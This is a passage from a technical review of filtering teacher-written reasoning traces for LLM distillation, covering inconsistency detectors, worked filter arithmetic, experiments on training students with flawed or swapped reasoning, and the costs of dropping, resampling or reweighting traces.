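| *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models*, flag for invalid reasoning | Flagged | Possibly missed, since nonsense is not a mathematical error | Depends on whether the judge counts circularity as an error |
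| Narayanan and colleagues, first prompt | BAD | BAD | BAD |
| Narayanan and colleagues, second prompt | GREAT or ALRIGHT | BAD | GREAT or ALRIGHT |

Inconsistency rates from different rubrics are hard to compare. Jia and colleagues exclude responses with no valid answer, whereas Cao and colleagues label them "None" and count them as inconsistent. After reinforcement learning on visual puzzles, Cao and colleagues found inconsistency in 16.3 percent of responses from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and in 100 percent of those from the much smaller Qwen2-VL-2B. They note that small models may write incomplete or empty reasoning, so many of Qwen2-VL-2B's responses may have had no conclusion for the answer to contradict.

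Whether the judge sees the answer also matters. In *Long Grounded Thoughts* (2025), a fairly small local model receives the question, the answer and the reasoning, is told that the answer is always correct, and judges whether the reasoning supports it. This takes little enough compute for a large dataset, but showing the judge an answer and calling it correct may encourage it to find support that isn't there. Ovalle and colleagues hid the answer and asked the judge which option the text supported, but a judge can then solve the problem itself and report its own result. A builder can test for both errors by inserting a mistake into sound reasoning, keeping the correct answer, and checking whether the judge flags the mismatch.

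These judges all evaluate the trace as a whole. *EntroCoT* (2026) instead divides it into segments to find where the reasoning goes wrong.

### A worked filter

Suppose 10,000 traces have passed a correctness filter, and 8 percent of them are inconsistent. A detector catches 90 percent of the inconsistent traces and wrongly flags 5 percent of the consistent ones.

| | Inconsistent | Consistent | Total |
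| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discarded | 720 | 460 | 1,180 |
| Kept | 80 | 8,740 | 8,820 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,180 discarded traces, 61 percent are inconsistent. The share of inconsistent traces in the dataset falls from 8 percent to 0.9 percent.

If π is the share of inconsistent traces at the start, c the share of them that the detector catches, and f the share of consistent traces that it flags, then the inconsistent share of the discarded traces is

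πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

With the same detector, this share depends heavily on π:

| Inconsistent at the start | Traces discarded | Inconsistent share of discarded traces | Inconsistent share of kept traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 585 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 8% | 1,180 | 61% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 3,050 | 89% | 4.3% |

At 1 percent, the filter throws away 495 good traces to remove 90 bad ones.

For ordinary mathematics, 8 percent is probably too high. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that valid reasoning and correct answers almost always went together on MATH-500, and explains that a wrong argument seldom reaches the right answer when so many answers are possible. When models had to choose the better of two responses, they often chose correctly but gave a flawed critique.

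Training can raise the rate of mismatches between reasoning and answer. Based on averages that Jia and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on five visual benchmarks, the share of its correct answers with inconsistent reasoning rose from about 3.5 percent to about 11.6 percent after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. Altered decoding could produce a rate anywhere from close to that of ordinary decoding to well above 30 percent, depending on the strength of the alteration.

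The detector's error rates are uncertain too. Karnik and colleagues trained a monitor to predict whether a judge would find a driving model's reasoning correct. It caught 86.4 percent of the incorrect traces and wrongly flagged 10.3 percent of the correct ones. The task was to compare reasoning with camera images, so these rates may not carry over to mathematics. If they did, the filter in the example would discard about 1,640 traces, 42 percent of them inconsistent, and 1.3 percent of the remaining traces would be inconsistent. The measured rates also depend on the labels. When a different model relabelled the traces from 100 scenes, the monitor caught only 71.2 percent of the incorrect ones.

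A second check can recover some of the consistent traces that the first detector flagged. Suppose a stronger judge reads only the 1,180 flagged traces, confirms 95 percent of the inconsistent ones and clears 80 percent of the consistent ones. The builder then discards 776 traces, of which 88 percent are inconsistent, and needs 1,180 judgements from the stronger judge instead of 10,000. About 1.3 percent of the kept data would be inconsistent, slightly more than with the first detector alone. The judge will recover fewer traces if it tends to make the same false alarms as the first detector.

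Reading a sample of the discarded traces by hand shows how many of them were good, but estimating how many bad traces the detector missed requires a large sample of the kept ones. With 80 inconsistent traces among 8,820, a random sample of 200 would contain about two on average, and roughly one sample in six would contain none. Planting traces with known errors is a quicker way to estimate how many the detector misses, but the estimate will be too optimistic if the planted errors are easier to spot than the teacher's own.

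## What students learn from inconsistent traces

A filter that discards hundreds of good traces is worth running only if inconsistent traces harm the student. Experiments on whether they do seem to contradict each other, largely because some score the student's answers and others score its reasoning.

### Three ways to score a student

A student's answer can be right or wrong, its reasoning steps can be valid or invalid, and its reasoning and answer can agree or disagree. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) includes a counting problem that shows how these three properties can vary separately. A pupil must choose four courses from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin, including English and at least one mathematics course. Gemma 2 27B split the possible selections into three cases, counted three in each and answered 9.

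The trace reaches the correct answer, 9, and its reasoning leads to that answer, but most of the argument is invalid. The second and third cases both include "another math course", so they count the programs from the first case again and leave out every program with only one mathematics course. A correctness filter and a consistency filter would both keep this trace.

### Better answers with worse steps

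Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, scored both the answers and the reasoning steps of a student model trained on medical questions. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote two solutions for each of 10,178 training questions from MedQA, which is drawn from US medical licensing exams. They kept the solutions with the right answer. When the teacher couldn't produce enough of those, they showed it the answer and had it write a solution, which produced 4.3 percent of the traces. They then fine-tuned the student, Qwen3-8B, on the traces.

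The student's accuracy on single attempts rose from 72.9 to 76.3 percent, and its accuracy by majority vote over 64 attempts rose from 74.7 to 84.1 percent. A judging model, Kimi-K2.6, then read one trace per test question and marked each step as correct, wrong or uncertain. Among the steps not marked uncertain, the share with a factual error rose from 30.6 to 50.3 percent, compared with 17.3 percent for the teacher.

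On the 784 questions that both models answered correctly in the audited trace, the error rate was 22.1 percent for the base model and 37.5 percent for the distilled one, so harder questions can't explain the increase. A filter that checks only for correct answers would keep all of these traces. In one printed example, both models choose the right option, but the distilled model confuses an impaired diluting ability with an impaired concentrating ability while discussing another option.

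The error rate rose mostly because the distilled model wrote far fewer correct steps, and partly because it wrote more wrong ones. On these questions, the distilled model wrote about 3.8 correct steps and 2.3 wrong steps per trace, while the base model wrote 6.2 correct and 1.8 wrong.

Two clinical experts labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them, and each found a gap of about 13 points between the base and distilled models. Two other judging models gave gaps from 7.7 to 14.3 points, smaller than the 19.8 points from Kimi-K2.6. The direction of the change is well supported, but its size depends on the judge.

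The audit doesn't measure whether a trace agrees with its answer, since a trace can make a false statement about a rejected option and still lead clearly to the answer it gives. The training traces weren't especially bad, as the teacher made fewer errors than the student did before training. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a capable student can learn to write like an expert without the knowledge to get each claim right, and that checking the option letter tests very few of those claims.

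In one control, retraining the student without the 4.3 percent of traces written with the answer in view reduced the average increase in step errors on the first 500 questions from 16.0 to 11.8 points. Those traces therefore accounted for about a quarter of the increase. Lee and colleagues had already found that such leaked traces can lower answer accuracy too. Their student's score on MATH-500 fell by 16.2 points.

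The result doesn't hold everywhere. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with short explanations, the step error rate fell slightly, from 9.2 to 8.6 percent. On MedQA, Mistral-7B, a weaker student, raised its accuracy from 48.6 to 67.6 percent, and its step error rate fell from 56.5 to 49.1 percent. Step error rates rose less for larger Qwen3 students than for the 8-billion-parameter one, by an average of 3.9 points at 14 billion parameters and 5.2 at 32 billion.

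### A shortcut from question to answer

Wang and colleagues designed SCOTT's counterfactual examples to stop students from going straight from the question to the answer. Inconsistent traces could encourage this shortcut because their reasoning doesn't support the answer, so the student has to predict the answer from the question alone.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes this shortcut and proposes a training method, CoPeD, to prevent it. The researchers used gpt-3.5-turbo as the teacher and trained LLaMA2-7B on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult reasoning tasks. ChatGPT and GPT-4 judged whether each rationale supported the model's own answer and whether it supported the right answer. The table shows the average of their verdicts.

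| Model | Rationale supports its own answer | Rationale supports the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | 86.8% | 73.2% |
| Student, ordinary distillation | 74.2% | 59.3% |
| Student, CoPeD | 81.2% | 70.2% |

The first measure tests whether a rationale agrees with the answer, though Xie and colleagues call it faithfulness. After ordinary distillation, about a quarter of the student's rationales failed to support its own answer, roughly twice the teacher's rate. ChatGPT accepted 80.5 percent of this student's rationales and GPT-4 only 67.9 percent, but both judges ranked the models in the same order.

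CoPeD gives the student two tasks. In one, it writes a correct rationale, then the words "the rationale is right", then the answer. In the other, it receives an incorrect rationale labelled as wrong and has to write a correct one, without an answer. The student should therefore never practise giving the right answer after bad reasoning. However, the labels depend on whether the teacher's answer matched the answer key, so the painter trace that concludes $960 and answers 1,200 would have its rationale labelled correct.

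A second part of the method is meant to reduce the influence of such traces. It gives each example a weight that depends on the rationale loss L_r and the answer loss L_a:

w ∝ exp(−(L_r + L_a + |L_r − L_a|) / τ)

The last term is supposed to measure how well the rationale and answer fit together. But adding two numbers and the gap between them always gives twice the larger number, so the formula simplifies to

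w ∝ exp(−2 · max(L_r, L_a) / τ)

The answer loss therefore affects the weight only when it is larger than the rationale loss. With τ = 5, the best value Xie and colleagues found, and a rationale loss of 0.5, a consistent trace with an answer loss of 0.1 gets a relative weight of 0.82. If the answer contradicts the rationale and has a loss of 4, the weight drops to 0.20. But if the student has learned the shortcut of guessing the answer from the question, the answer loss might be only 0.3, and the weighting would then fail to reduce the contradictory trace's weight below 0.82.

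On the BIG-Bench Hard test questions, accuracy was 58.5 percent with ordinary distillation, 60.9 percent with the weights, 63.1 percent with the two tasks and 69.8 percent with both. Weighting by the gap |L_r − L_a| alone gave 59.8 percent. With Mistral-7B as the student, the full method added only 2.7 points.

These results fit the shortcut explanation, but Xie and colleagues didn't test it directly by removing or changing the student's rationale and checking whether its answer changed. Results from other distilled models are evidence against the explanation. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, distilled reasoning models changed their initial answer after reasoning in 65 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for instruction-tuned models. Jiang and colleagues asked their medical models for an answer before any reasoning. The average probability of the option the model would finally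 choose was 0.75 before distillation and 0.64 after, so the distilled model's answer seems to have been less fixed in advance, even though its steps got worse.

### Agreement after copying whole traces

A student can also lose agreement between its reasoning and its answer by copying the teacher's habits. *EKLAV* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trained models to rank documents and tables by relevance to a query. Its alternative to ordinary distillation lets the student read the teacher's reasoning during training but computes the loss only on the answer. With either method, the student writes its own reasoning at test time.

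To measure agreement on tables, they recorded how often the reasoning mentioned each table and how late the last mention came, then calculated how well these two measures predicted the table the model ranked first. Scores range from 0, where the mentions carry no information about the choice, to 1, where they determine it.

| Qwen3-8B | Link between reasoning and choice |
| --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.373 |
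| Trained on answers, without the teacher's reasoning | 0.317 |
| Trained on answers, with the teacher's reasoning as context | 0.264 |
| Trained to copy reasoning and answers | 0.144 |

The students that copied whole traces had the weakest link between their traces and their answers. In a separate test on passages, 16 percent of their traces reversed an earlier verdict, compared with 5 percent for the alternative. Singh and colleagues think these students imitate the teacher by giving an early opinion and then elaborating on it, but sometimes contradict that opinion when later evidence goes against it.

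Counting mentions is a crude way to measure agreement. A long trace that discusses every table several times will score low even if it ends by naming the table it ranks first. The students that copied whole traces also wrote longer ones. The alternative isn't a general remedy either, since early results on mathematics showed the opposite pattern.

### Right answers after deliberately wrong reasoning

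In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested whether training a student model only on broken reasoning ruins its answers. They used questions with short, checkable reasoning. One question gives a list of jobs and dates and asks where Morus Hasratyan worked while he was at Haigazian University. The correct reasoning has two steps, identifying the time relation as "during" and picking out the fact that he was at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975.

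For the incorrect version, the researchers inserted the wrong kind of relation and an irrelevant fact, such as a job at a different university, but kept the museum as the final answer. These training traces have the same structure as the painter trace. They also trained students on answers alone. The datasets are CoTemp QA, which asks about overlapping events; MARCO, which has real search queries; and bAbI, which has simple synthetic stories.

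| Dataset and student | Answers only | Correct reasoning | Incorrect reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

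Students trained on incorrect reasoning did better than those trained on correct reasoning in three of the seven comparisons and worse in four. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the students learned the form of the traces and ignored their meaning. This is much the same shortcut that Xie and colleagues want to prevent, but it looks harmless here because the main score is answer accuracy.

Students trained on answers alone beat those trained on correct reasoning in five of the seven rows. Most of these questions evidently don't require written reasoning, so incorrect reasoning can do little harm. Long mathematics problems could give a very different result.

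The students reasoned less accurately after training on incorrect reasoning. On CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B named the right relation 20.4 percent of the time, compared with 47.1 percent after training on correct reasoning. The scores for finding the right fact are harder to believe, because on MARCO both models found it more often after training on wrong facts. Qwen3-1.7B scored 52.5 percent, compared with 40.6 percent after training on correct ones. Perhaps some of the supposedly wrong passages contained the relevant information, or the scoring was too lenient.

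Bhambri and colleagues also tested whether correct reasoning and correct answers were statistically related in the students trained on incorrect reasoning. They found no significant relation in either of the small models and concluded that the two are independent, but a nonsignificant test can't establish independence. The test also covered only students whose training had deliberately separated the reasoning from the answer, so the result is weak evidence about students trained on ordinary traces.

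### Swapping traces between problems

Another way to break the link between reasoning and answer is to pair each problem and its correct answer with the reasoning from a different problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) did this with mazes in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained small models from scratch to write out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, followed by a path to the goal, so a program could check every step.

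A model trained on paths alone found a valid path for 10.0 percent of mazes like those in training. This rose to 79.9 percent when the training data also included the correct search steps, and to 83.3 percent when it included steps swapped in from other mazes. None of the search traces from the model trained on swapped steps were valid. Training on swapped steps also worked better on some unfamiliar mazes. One set of models trained on cave-like mazes solved 62.1 percent of mazes of another cave-like type when trained with correct steps and 95.4 percent when trained with swapped ones.

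Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) got a different result with synthetic arithmetic in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. Each problem describes linked quantities, such as the number of manatees in each salt marsh and of organs in each manatee, and the solution calculates them in order. The team trained 124-million-parameter models on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on longer ones. In the shuffled sets, they scrambled the opening sentences of each trace into unreadable text and left the rest intact.

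| Reasoning in the training traces | Accuracy, up to 15 operations | Accuracy, 20 operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 100.0% | 83.3% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 83.9% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 43.5% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 16.5% |
| None | 87.6% | 18.0% |

Swapped reasoning looks harmful when compared with the last row, where the model used no reasoning at all and did better on familiar problems. On longer problems, both versions scored close to the 15 percent that a model would get by always answering zero. Most of the swapped model's correct answers were on short problems, which it could solve without useful reasoning.

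Shuffled traces fail the validity check but still end in intact calculations that lead to the answer. Swapped traces also fail the check, and they end on another problem's result. The difference in what students learn from the two could come from whether the trace agrees with the answer, but shuffled traces also keep the problem's own numbers and most of its working, which would help the student whether or not the conclusion agreed with the answer.

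The model trained only on correct traces still reached some correct answers through invalid reasoning. This was true of 0.5 percent of its correct answers on problems with 15 operations and 31.6 percent on problems with 23. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had no syntax or arithmetic errors and failed only because a step used the wrong quantity from the problem.

It isn't clear why swapped reasoning helped with mazes and hurt with arithmetic. On mazes, the extra tokens may give a model room for internal computation even when their content is irrelevant. The three studies with deliberately broken traces share an author, Subbarao Kambhampati, so a replication by another group would be useful.

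The most relevant result for someone with a real dataset may come from a smaller maze experiment, in which Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces. Swapping a small share lowered accuracy, but as the share grew, accuracy eventually recovered, and it matched or exceeded the original once nearly all the traces were swapped. They take this to mean that the consistency of the training set as a whole matters more than whether its traces are correct.

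A plausible explanation is that a student can learn to ignore reasoning that is always irrelevant. If the reasoning usually helps, ignoring it lowers accuracy on most examples, and relying on it causes errors on the rest. A dataset with 8 percent inconsistent traces is much closer to this second case. The results with fully swapped mazes, which showed no harm, may therefore understate the harm from ordinary contamination.

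### Traces that end in wrong answers

Chandra and colleagues tested training on traces that a correctness filter would throw away. For each problem, they sampled 64 solutions from a stronger model, usually Gemma 2 27B, and picked one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer where they could. They trained separate students on the right-answer solutions, the wrong-answer solutions, and solutions written by people, which were all correct.

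Gemma 2 2B scored 29 percent on GSM8K after training on human solutions, 38 percent after training on model solutions with right answers, and 40 percent after training on model solutions with wrong answers. Each training set had 594 examples. Llama 3.1 8B scored 39, 58 and 59 percent after training on the same three kinds of solutions. On MATH-500, the advantage of wrong-answer solutions over human solutions was much smaller. Gemma 2 2B scored 19 percent compared with 17, a difference of ten problems.

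Most of these wrong-answer traces probably state the answer their reasoning reaches. In the painter problem, for example, the reasoning would lead to 960 and the trace would state 960. Chandra and colleagues sorted traces by final answer without checking that it matched the reasoning, so some contradictions are likely, but ordinary sampling produces relatively few. The experiment shows that a student can learn from a consistent trace with a mistake in it, but it gives no reason to keep a trace that reaches 960 and states 1,200.

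A wrong answer may follow many good steps. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's wrong-answer traces and found only minor problems in six. They also read ten right-answer traces and found fundamental flaws in four. The samples are tiny, but they help explain why sorting traces by final answer did so poorly at separating good reasoning from bad.

Correctness mattered far more on Countdown, where a model must reach a target number by combining three or four given numbers. The three students reached 34 to 38 percent accuracy after training on right answers, compared with 16 to 21 percent after training on wrong ones. Both sets of answers came from the same teacher, so writing style is unlikely to explain the gap.

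### Closeness to the student's own distribution

Chandra and colleagues give two reasons why flawed solutions written by a model can train a student better than correct ones written by humans. The flawed solutions contain usable steps, and they are closer to what the student would write itself. The student assigns a higher probability to familiar text, so its loss starts lower and training needs to change its style less.

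One test of closeness used Gemma 2 27B to paraphrase the human solutions without adding detail or changing their correctness. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 17 to 20 percent. Gemma 2 9B's rose from 30 to 37 percent, higher than with either set of model-written solutions. But the paraphrases lowered the base model's perplexity by only about 3 percent, from 3.996 to 3.873. That seems a small change to produce such gains, so the paraphrasing may also have made the steps clearer or more uniform.

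A second experiment shows that closeness leaves much unexplained. The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B for completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with its solutions that reached the right answer.

| Training set for Gemma 2 2B | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Loss at the start of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human solutions | 17% | 0.86 |
| Model solutions, right answers | 23% | 0.57 |
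| Model solutions, wrong answers | 19% | 0.58 |
| 25% completely flawed | 18% | 0.55 |
| 50% completely flawed | 14% | 0.59 |
| 75% completely flawed | 12% | 0.58 |
| 100% completely flawed | 8% | 0.59 |

The six model-written sets have almost the same starting loss, but accuracy after training ranges from 8 to 23 percent. Closeness to the student model's own output may explain why model solutions can beat human ones, but the quality of the reasoning explains most of the variation among the model solutions. Training only on flawed solutions produced lower accuracy than the 12 percent the untrained model scored without examples.

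When a quarter of the training traces were flawed, the student scored 5 points lower than one trained on the right-answer set. Chandra and colleagues describe the student as tolerant of flawed traces because it still matched the one trained on human solutions. For a developer who already has model-written traces, the right-answer set is the more useful comparison, and the 5-point loss is substantial.

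Other work supports a weaker version of the closeness explanation. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that teachers with 671 and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than the 32-billion-parameter QwQ. Traces from the GPT-OSS family, which is less closely related to the students, often gave worse results. But Qwen3-4B-Thinking was also a poor teacher for the larger Qwen3-14B, so being from the same family isn't enough to make a model a good teacher.

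The benefit may also depend on how many attempts the student gets. In *Learning What to Imitate* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B averaged 11.1 percent per attempt on AIME 2024 after training on student-written traces and 8.7 percent after training on teacher-written ones. With 64 attempts at each problem, the model trained on teacher-written traces solved more problems, 46.7 percent compared with 41.7 percent. That difference is only one or two problems on a 30-problem test, but it fits the idea that a teacher can show a student approaches it would rarely find alone.

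*Hint Tuning* (2026) instead attributes the benefit of unfiltered traces to their variety. A model trained on 1,000 unfiltered traces scored 50.0 percent on AIME 2025, compared with 43.3 percent for one trained on only the 421 traces with correct answers. The filter had removed many of the long attempts at hard problems. But the unfiltered set was also more than twice as large, which could account for some or all of the gain.

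### Which experiments changed agreement

The studies look less contradictory once the changes to the training data and the outcomes are side by side.

| Study | What changed in training | Did agreement in the training traces change? | Outcomes scored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jiang and colleagues | Model before and after distillation | No | Answers and validity |
| Xie and colleagues | Tasks and weights | Indirectly, through the weights | Answers and agreement |
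| Singh and colleagues | Which tokens count in the loss | No | Answers and a rough measure of agreement |
| Bhambri and colleagues | Correct or incorrect reasoning before a right answer | Yes, together with validity | Answers and validity |
| Valmeekam and colleagues | Own or swapped reasoning before a right answer | Yes, together with validity | Answers and validity |
| Puduppully and colleagues | Correct, shuffled, swapped or no reasoning before a right answer | Yes, together with validity | Answers and validity |
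| Chandra and colleagues | Traces with right or wrong final answers | Probably very little | Answers |

The findings of the medical audit and the experiments with deliberately wrong reasoning are compatible. In both, a student's answers can stay as accurate or improve while its reasoning steps get worse. Chandra and colleagues scored only answers, so their students' reasoning could also have become worse without affecting the results.

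None of these experiments varied only whether the reasoning agrees with the final answer. This is hard to do with traces that have passed a correctness filter. Their final answers are all correct, so making a trace inconsistent means changing its reasoning so that it no longer implies the correct answer.

Traces with wrong reasoning can avoid this problem. A researcher could take many traces like the one that concludes $960 and use a script to make three versions of each, changing only the final line. In that example, the answer 960 matches the reasoning but is wrong, 600 contradicts the reasoning and is also wrong, and 1,200 contradicts the reasoning but is right. The researcher would then train a separate student on each set, mixed with the same sound traces to keep the test close to an ordinary dataset. The first two sets would differ only in whether the answer agrees with the reasoning,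 and the last two would differ in whether the answer is right.

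## What filtering gains and what it costs

A developer who suspects a trace is faulty can drop it, have the teacher model solve the problem again, repair the text, or keep the trace but give it less weight in training. All four options change the dataset as a whole, so a filter can remove bad reasoning and still produce a worse student model.

| Response | Size of the training set | Difficulty | Diversity |
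| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop the trace | Smaller | Shifts towards problems the teacher finds easy | Loses long and unusual attempts |
| Sample again | About the same, after more generation | Keeps more of the hard problems | Keeps the range of problems |
| Repair the trace | The same | The same, if the repair works | Shifts towards the repairing model's style |
| Lower its weight | The same on paper, smaller in effect | Depends on which traces lose weight | Keeps everything, but unequally |

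### Dropping traces

When Zhou and colleagues built an economics dataset, their correctness filter kept only 868 of 1,800 problems, or 48 percent. They had drawn the problems from the 15 categories that were hardest for language models, taking more from categories with higher error rates. Each problem had only one trace, so dropping a trace also meant losing the problem.

All 15 categories remain after filtering, but Zhou and colleagues don't say in what proportions. The filter almost unavoidably tilts the set towards easy problems, because a teacher gets those right more often. If the teacher solved half of the 1,800 problems 80 percent of the time and the other half 16.4 percent of the time, the filter would keep 720 easier problems and 148 harder ones, 868 in total. The harder half's share would fall from 50 to 17 percent, which would undo much of the effort that went into choosing hard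 categories.

The hard problems that survive are also more likely to have bad reasoning. One of the printed questions, about a negotiation in several rounds, has only two options. A teacher that can solve 20 percent of such two-option questions and guesses the rest gets 60 percent right, and two thirds of those right answers are lucky guesses. If it can solve 90 percent, only about 5 percent of its right answers are lucky guesses. A consistency filter would remove the guesses whose reasoning doesn't support the chosen option, so even a perfect filter would remove more hard problems than easy ones.

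A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 300 held-out problems rose from 48.3 to 59.7 percent after it was trained on the 868 traces. The filter's contribution to this gain is unknown because no student was trained on all 1,800 traces for comparison.

*DART-Math* (2024) measured this bias toward easier problems in part of MetaMathQA, a large set of mathematics solutions. That part consists of sampled solutions to problems from the MATH training set, with the incorrect ones removed. The hardest of the five difficulty levels has the most problems in the original set, but more than half of those problems are missing from the filtered set, and only 10.5 percent of the remaining solutions are for that level.

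Dropping traces can also remove variety. *Hint Tuning* compares a model trained on 1,000 unfiltered traces with one trained on only the 421 correct ones. The standard deviation of trace length was more than four times as large in the full set. The model trained on the full set was better, scoring 53.3 percent on HMMT 2025, a competition with 30 problems, compared with 33.3 percent for the other model.

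Filtering can make a student express less doubt. *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) compared a student trained on all of its rationales with one trained after filtering out those that referred to the supplied diagnosis. The first student corrected itself 0.83 times per response and the second 0.15 times, compared with 0.28 for the teacher. Filtering also cut explicit statements of uncertainty by about half. The suggested reason is that many of the removed rationales had argued against the supplied diagnosis, so removing them also removed much of the hedging.

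### Sampling again

Sampling again can recover some of the lost problems. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a schedule in which a model might get two attempts at every problem, ten more at those it failed, and a hundred more at those it still hasn't solved. *DART-Math* found that models from the DeepSeekMath family reached a correct answer on more than 99 percent of MATH-500 problems when given enough attempts.

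Extra attempts help more on some problems than on others. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) examined how much the wrong answers to each problem varied, and found some problems where a model fails often and nearly always gives the same wrong answer. This suggests a fixed misunderstanding, which more samples will mostly repeat.

Sampling a problem a hundred times also makes it more likely that unsound reasoning will reach the right answer at least once. If each unsound attempt has a 2 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one in a hundred will is 87 percent. When the teacher can't solve a problem soundly, every trace that passes the correctness filter reached the right answer by luck. Resampling therefore restores the hard problems but adds more suspect traces among them. A developer who records how many attempts each trace took can first check those that took the most.

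### What the large curation study found

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, tested each step in building a reasoning dataset, from choosing questions to choosing a teacher. Their conference version, *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, covers more than 1,000 controlled experiments. To test answer filters, they generated 63,200 answers with DeepSeek-R1, applied a filter, and sampled 31,600 of the answers that passed. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and averaged its scores over eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science. These are some of the results for filters on mathematics data:

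| Filter | Average, all benchmarks | Average, mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, all 63,200 answers | 41.9 | 65.6 |
| Random half | 41.6 | 64.8 |
| Shortest answers | 41.1 | 63.7 |
| Non-English answers removed | 41.1 | 63.1 |
| Verification by a GPT model | 40.0 | 61.4 |
| Long paragraphs removed | 38.0 | 64.5 |

The unfiltered set is twice as large as the others, so the random half is the fairer comparison. No filter beat the random half on mathematics data. Verification by a GPT model, the closest method in the table to a correctness filter, scored 1.6 points lower than the random half on average and 3.4 points lower on mathematics, but slightly higher on science.

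For code data, the best filter was a small classifier trained to prefer DeepSeek-R1's answers to GPT-4o-mini's. For science data, the best filter kept the eight longest answers. Neither did clearly better than training on all the answers, and Guha and colleagues left answer filtering out of their final recipe.

Halving the dataset at random lowered scores by only 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error. At this scale, then, the harm from filtering seems to depend more on which traces a filter removes than on how many. A loss of hard problems would fit this pattern. Guha and colleagues' best methods for choosing questions favored difficult ones or ones that drew long responses, and these methods beat random choice by about 4 points for mathematics and 6 for code. But they didn't test whether verification had removed hard problems.

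These results provide little evidence about a consistency filter. DeepSeek-R1 generated the answers with unaltered decoding, so probably few of them contradicted their reasoning, and none of the filters named in the main text compares the reasoning with the answer.

*OpenMMReasoner* (2025), a project on questions about images, found that filtering by difficulty and by length each lowered performance. The team attributed the drop to less varied answers and kept all 583,000 examples. Filtering for correctness may add little, since student models in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) got most of the usual gain in mathematics from incorrect traces alone.

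Filtering helped in *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025), where a model that both interprets and generates images trained on its own outputs. On the hardest mathematics problems, its success rate was 23 percent after training on filtered data and 16 percent after training on randomly chosen, unfiltered data. A model with such low success rates probably writes mostly wrong solutions, so a filter has far more to remove than it would from DeepSeek-R1's output.

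### A filter for steps that lead away from the answer

*EntroCoT* tests the reasoning as well as the answer. In one of its examples, from MetaMathQA, Jerry takes two 2-gram antacids that are 5 percent zinc and an unknown number of 1-gram antacids that are 15 percent zinc, for a total of 650 milligrams of zinc. The trace includes the zinc from only one of the large antacids, which gives 3.67 small ones. It then rounds down to 3 because nobody can take a fraction of an antacid. The correct answer is exactly 3, so a filter that checks only the final answer keeps the trace.

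The method works as follows:

1. DeepSeek-R1 reads the trace and computes the entropy at each token, H = −∑ᵥ p(v) log p(v), where p(v) is the probability it gives to token v. Entropy is high when the model is unsure what comes next.
2. A program cuts the trace into five segments at high-entropy tokens. It makes more cuts in parts of the trace with more of these tokens, and spaces the cuts apart.
3. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, receives the problem and the first k segments, then continues to an answer. It does this eight times for each k from 1 to 4. These continuations are called rollouts, and the share that reach the correct answer is âₖ. The last segment stays out because it may state the answer.
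4. The program keeps the trace if â₁ ≤ â₂ ≤ â₃ ≤ â₄. If any added segment lowers the success rate, it discards the whole trace.

The method also excludes traces from training when every rollout from them failed. Their problems may be extremely hard, or their reasoning may be harmful.

The table gives invented counts of successful rollouts, out of eight, for four traces of the painter problem.

| Trace | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | Result |
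| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound calculation | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | Kept |
| Concludes 960, then starts over | 7 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Discarded |
| Fiber and XML | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | Kept |
| Circular argument from 1,200 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | Kept |

The rule can catch the swapped paintings because they lead the smaller model to the wrong total. It can miss the nonsense about fiber and XML if the model ignores that text and solves the problem from the question. It can also miss the circular argument, which states the answer in its first line, so every rollout can succeed. The method therefore tests whether the text leads a reader away from the correct answer, which overlaps with testing for consistency but isn't the same.

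Filtering kept 480,313 of about 859,000 traces from NuminaMath, a set of competition problems, and 344,405 of about 395,000 from MetaMathQA. The next table shows average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Student and dataset | All traces | EntroCoT | Same test, random cuts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MetaMathQA | 25.9% | 28.3% | 24.6% |
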